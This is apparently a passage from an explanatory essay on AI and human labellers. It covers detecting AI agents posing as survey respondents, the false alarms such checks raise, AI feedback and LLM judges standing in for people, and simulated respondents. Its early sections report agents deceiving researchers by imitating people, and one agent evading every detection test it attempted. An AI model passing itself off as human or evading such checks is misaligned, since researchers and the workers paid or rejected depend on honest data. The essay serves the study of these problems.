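A failed check is stronger evidence that a respondent is an agent when agents are more common. If 10 of 1,000 respondents are agents, the video check stops about eight of them and fails about 20 people, so most of those it removes are honest. If 200 are agents, it stops 166 and fails about 16 people. The text detector is riskier. If 100 of 1,000 respondents are agents imitating people, it would flag 28 agents and 45 people. The best existing detectors would catch only 12 of the agents at the same rate of false alarms.

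These errors can cost people money. Of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI-written answers, 17 rejected the work, 17 blocked the worker and seven withheld payment. Only five had used an automated detector. Most relied on signs such as an AI-like style or unusually fast completion, but the participants Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI took, if anything, longer than the others. Researchers could reduce the harm by paying everyone, as Xu and Malkin did, even if they later leave doubtful answers out of the analysis.

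*Dynamic Optical Test for Bot Identification (DOT-BI)* (2025) describes a quick check in which people pick out a number hidden in moving images. Prolific respondents took about 11 seconds, and 181 of 182 got it right. Visual tests can shut out blind and partially sighted workers, so researchers need an alternative for them.

Different checks often flag different people. In one of Rilla and colleagues' studies, 16 participants followed an instruction that only software should have been able to read, but just two of them had low scores on Google's automated bot check. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), the same Google check flagged 15 of about 1,800 American respondents, while Prolific's own check flagged none of them. Combining checks catches more agents, but each new check adds false alarms, and the disagreements don't show which check was right.

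Celebi and colleagues recommend running a broad preliminary study and recruiting for the main study only from people who gave high-quality answers. This lets researchers check workers on more than one occasion, but like any screening, it can skew the sample.

Zhang and colleagues are somewhat reassured by the cost of evading their tests. An expert who knew all the tests built an agent that evaded every one it attempted, but the agent cost $6.23 per survey, and each survey paid $1. That protection disappears when labels are expensive. Using such an agent for a legal comparison at $67, the price estimated earlier for ten minutes of a lawyer's time, would leave a large profit. Suppliers of specialists may know their workers better than a survey platform does, but those workers also have far more to gain from delegating the work to AI.

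### Replacing workers on purpose

Developers also use AI labels openly, because they are cheap and fast. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model compared replies for harmlessness using written principles, while people still labelled helpfulness. In 2023, Lee and colleagues at Google compared AI and human feedback on a summarising task. People preferred summaries from the model trained on AI feedback to those from a model trained without either kind of feedback 71% of the time, and preferred summaries from the model trained on human feedback to the same baseline 73% of the time.

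An older substitute for workers is a simple rule. In preference-based reinforcement learning, programs learn tasks such as walking from comparisons between clips, and researchers often generate the labels by picking the clip with the higher true score. Metcalf and colleagues tested this practice in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (2024), using crowd labels for simulated standing, walking and running. They found that synthetic labels were a good substitute in some circumstances. Human labels produced better performance early in training, while synthetic labels did so at the end. The two sets of labels could produce similar performance without agreeing closely, and training only on examples that people agreed about made little difference.

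That result supports using synthetic labels to develop and compare training methods. It doesn't carry over easily to chatbots, because a reply to a grieving user, unlike a simulated walker, has no true score. When a language model labels such replies, the labels reflect its own preferences, which someone has to check against people's.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror proposed a statistical test for this in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). At least three people label a modest set of items. The researchers leave out one person at a time, and ask whether the model or that person better matches the labels of the rest. The model wins against that person if the data show that

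$$\rho_{\text{model}} > \rho_{\text{person}} - \varepsilon$$

Here the model's $\rho$ is the share of items on which it matches the other people at least as well as the person does, and the person's $\rho$ is defined the same way against the model. The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects how much cheaper the model is, so it can be larger when the people are expensive experts. A model that wins against at least half of the people may replace them.

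This is a better standard than a high agreement score because it compares the model with the people it would replace, but it still measures quality by the other people's labels. In the earlier example, workers choose the better reply 75.5% of the time, except on a fifth of comparisons, where an authoritative tone leads 75.5% of them to choose the worse one. Suppose two models are tested on these comparisons. The first is misled by the tone every time but makes no other mistakes, so it is right on 80% of comparisons. The second is always right.

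| | Correct | Agrees with a typical worker |
|---|---|---|
| Another worker | 65.3% | 63.0% |
| Model that falls for the tone | 80.0% | 75.5% |
| Model that is always right | 100.0% | 65.3% |

Both models agree with workers more than workers agree with one another, but the flawed one scores much higher on this measure. A developer who chose a judge by its agreement with the crowd would pick the one with the crowd's weakness, and that judge would then apply the weakness without exception to millions of replies. Testing only against the crowd would also have led a developer to reject the better judge in Narayanan's 2026 study of summary ratings, a language model that tracked experts but not the crowd.

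### Simulated respondents

Other researchers want a model to replace a whole sample by answering as many invented people. Westwood's agent shows why this is difficult, although Westwood built it to produce believable individuals, not an accurate population. Characters assigned higher incomes reported higher rents, and older characters had older children. But no character under 30 owned a home, while 94.3% of those over 65 did. Each answer is plausible alone, but together they exaggerate the tendency for young people not to own homes, since plenty of real people under 30 do. There were also two items on a scale measuring a wish for chaos that no character endorsed.

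Wang and colleagues gave their agents much more detail by drawing a portrait of each person from that person's own answers, but the agents still responded differently from people. In a survey of doctoral students, an agent's answers varied in length about half as much as a real student's. In a survey on mental health at work, agents typically filled in ten optional fields, while people filled in two. In alignment research, the people who skip a question or give an awkward answer may be the ones the designer failed to anticipate.

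Answers written with AI can differ from human answers in opinion as well as style. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 29.6% of ordinary participants wanted drone operators to delete their data, compared with 11.1% of suspected AI users. The suspected AI answers mentioned more themes but were more alike. Researchers can therefore use a model to help think of possible answers, but not to estimate reliably how many people would give each one.

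### What people still supply

How far a model can take over depends on the worker's role. Where workers apply the designers' judgement for them, a model that applies the policy as the designers would can replace them well. People are still needed to write the policy and to decide cases it doesn't cover.

On factual questions, a model may be more accurate than people. Arbel and Hoffman hid a negotiated term in real contracts and asked readers to predict it. Laypeople were right about half the time, practising lawyers 59% of the time and language models 88%. When the parties had agreed to something unusual, the models' accuracy fell to about 60%, which still beat every human group. The researchers could measure accuracy only because they had the signed contracts. Where no such record exists, someone has to establish the answer, for example by running an experiment or examining a patient.

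A model can predict what a community thinks, but only the community's answers can confirm the prediction. Those answers change, so a prediction that was accurate last year needs testing again. It is even harder for a model to replace people's authority to decide. Predicting a vote perfectly doesn't give anyone a say, and people may object to not being asked even if they would have voted as predicted.

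In oversight experiments, researchers need to observe the mistakes people make. Carro and colleagues found that debate corrected people's judgements but not those of weaker AI models. If they had used only AI judges to save money, they would have reached the wrong conclusion about people.
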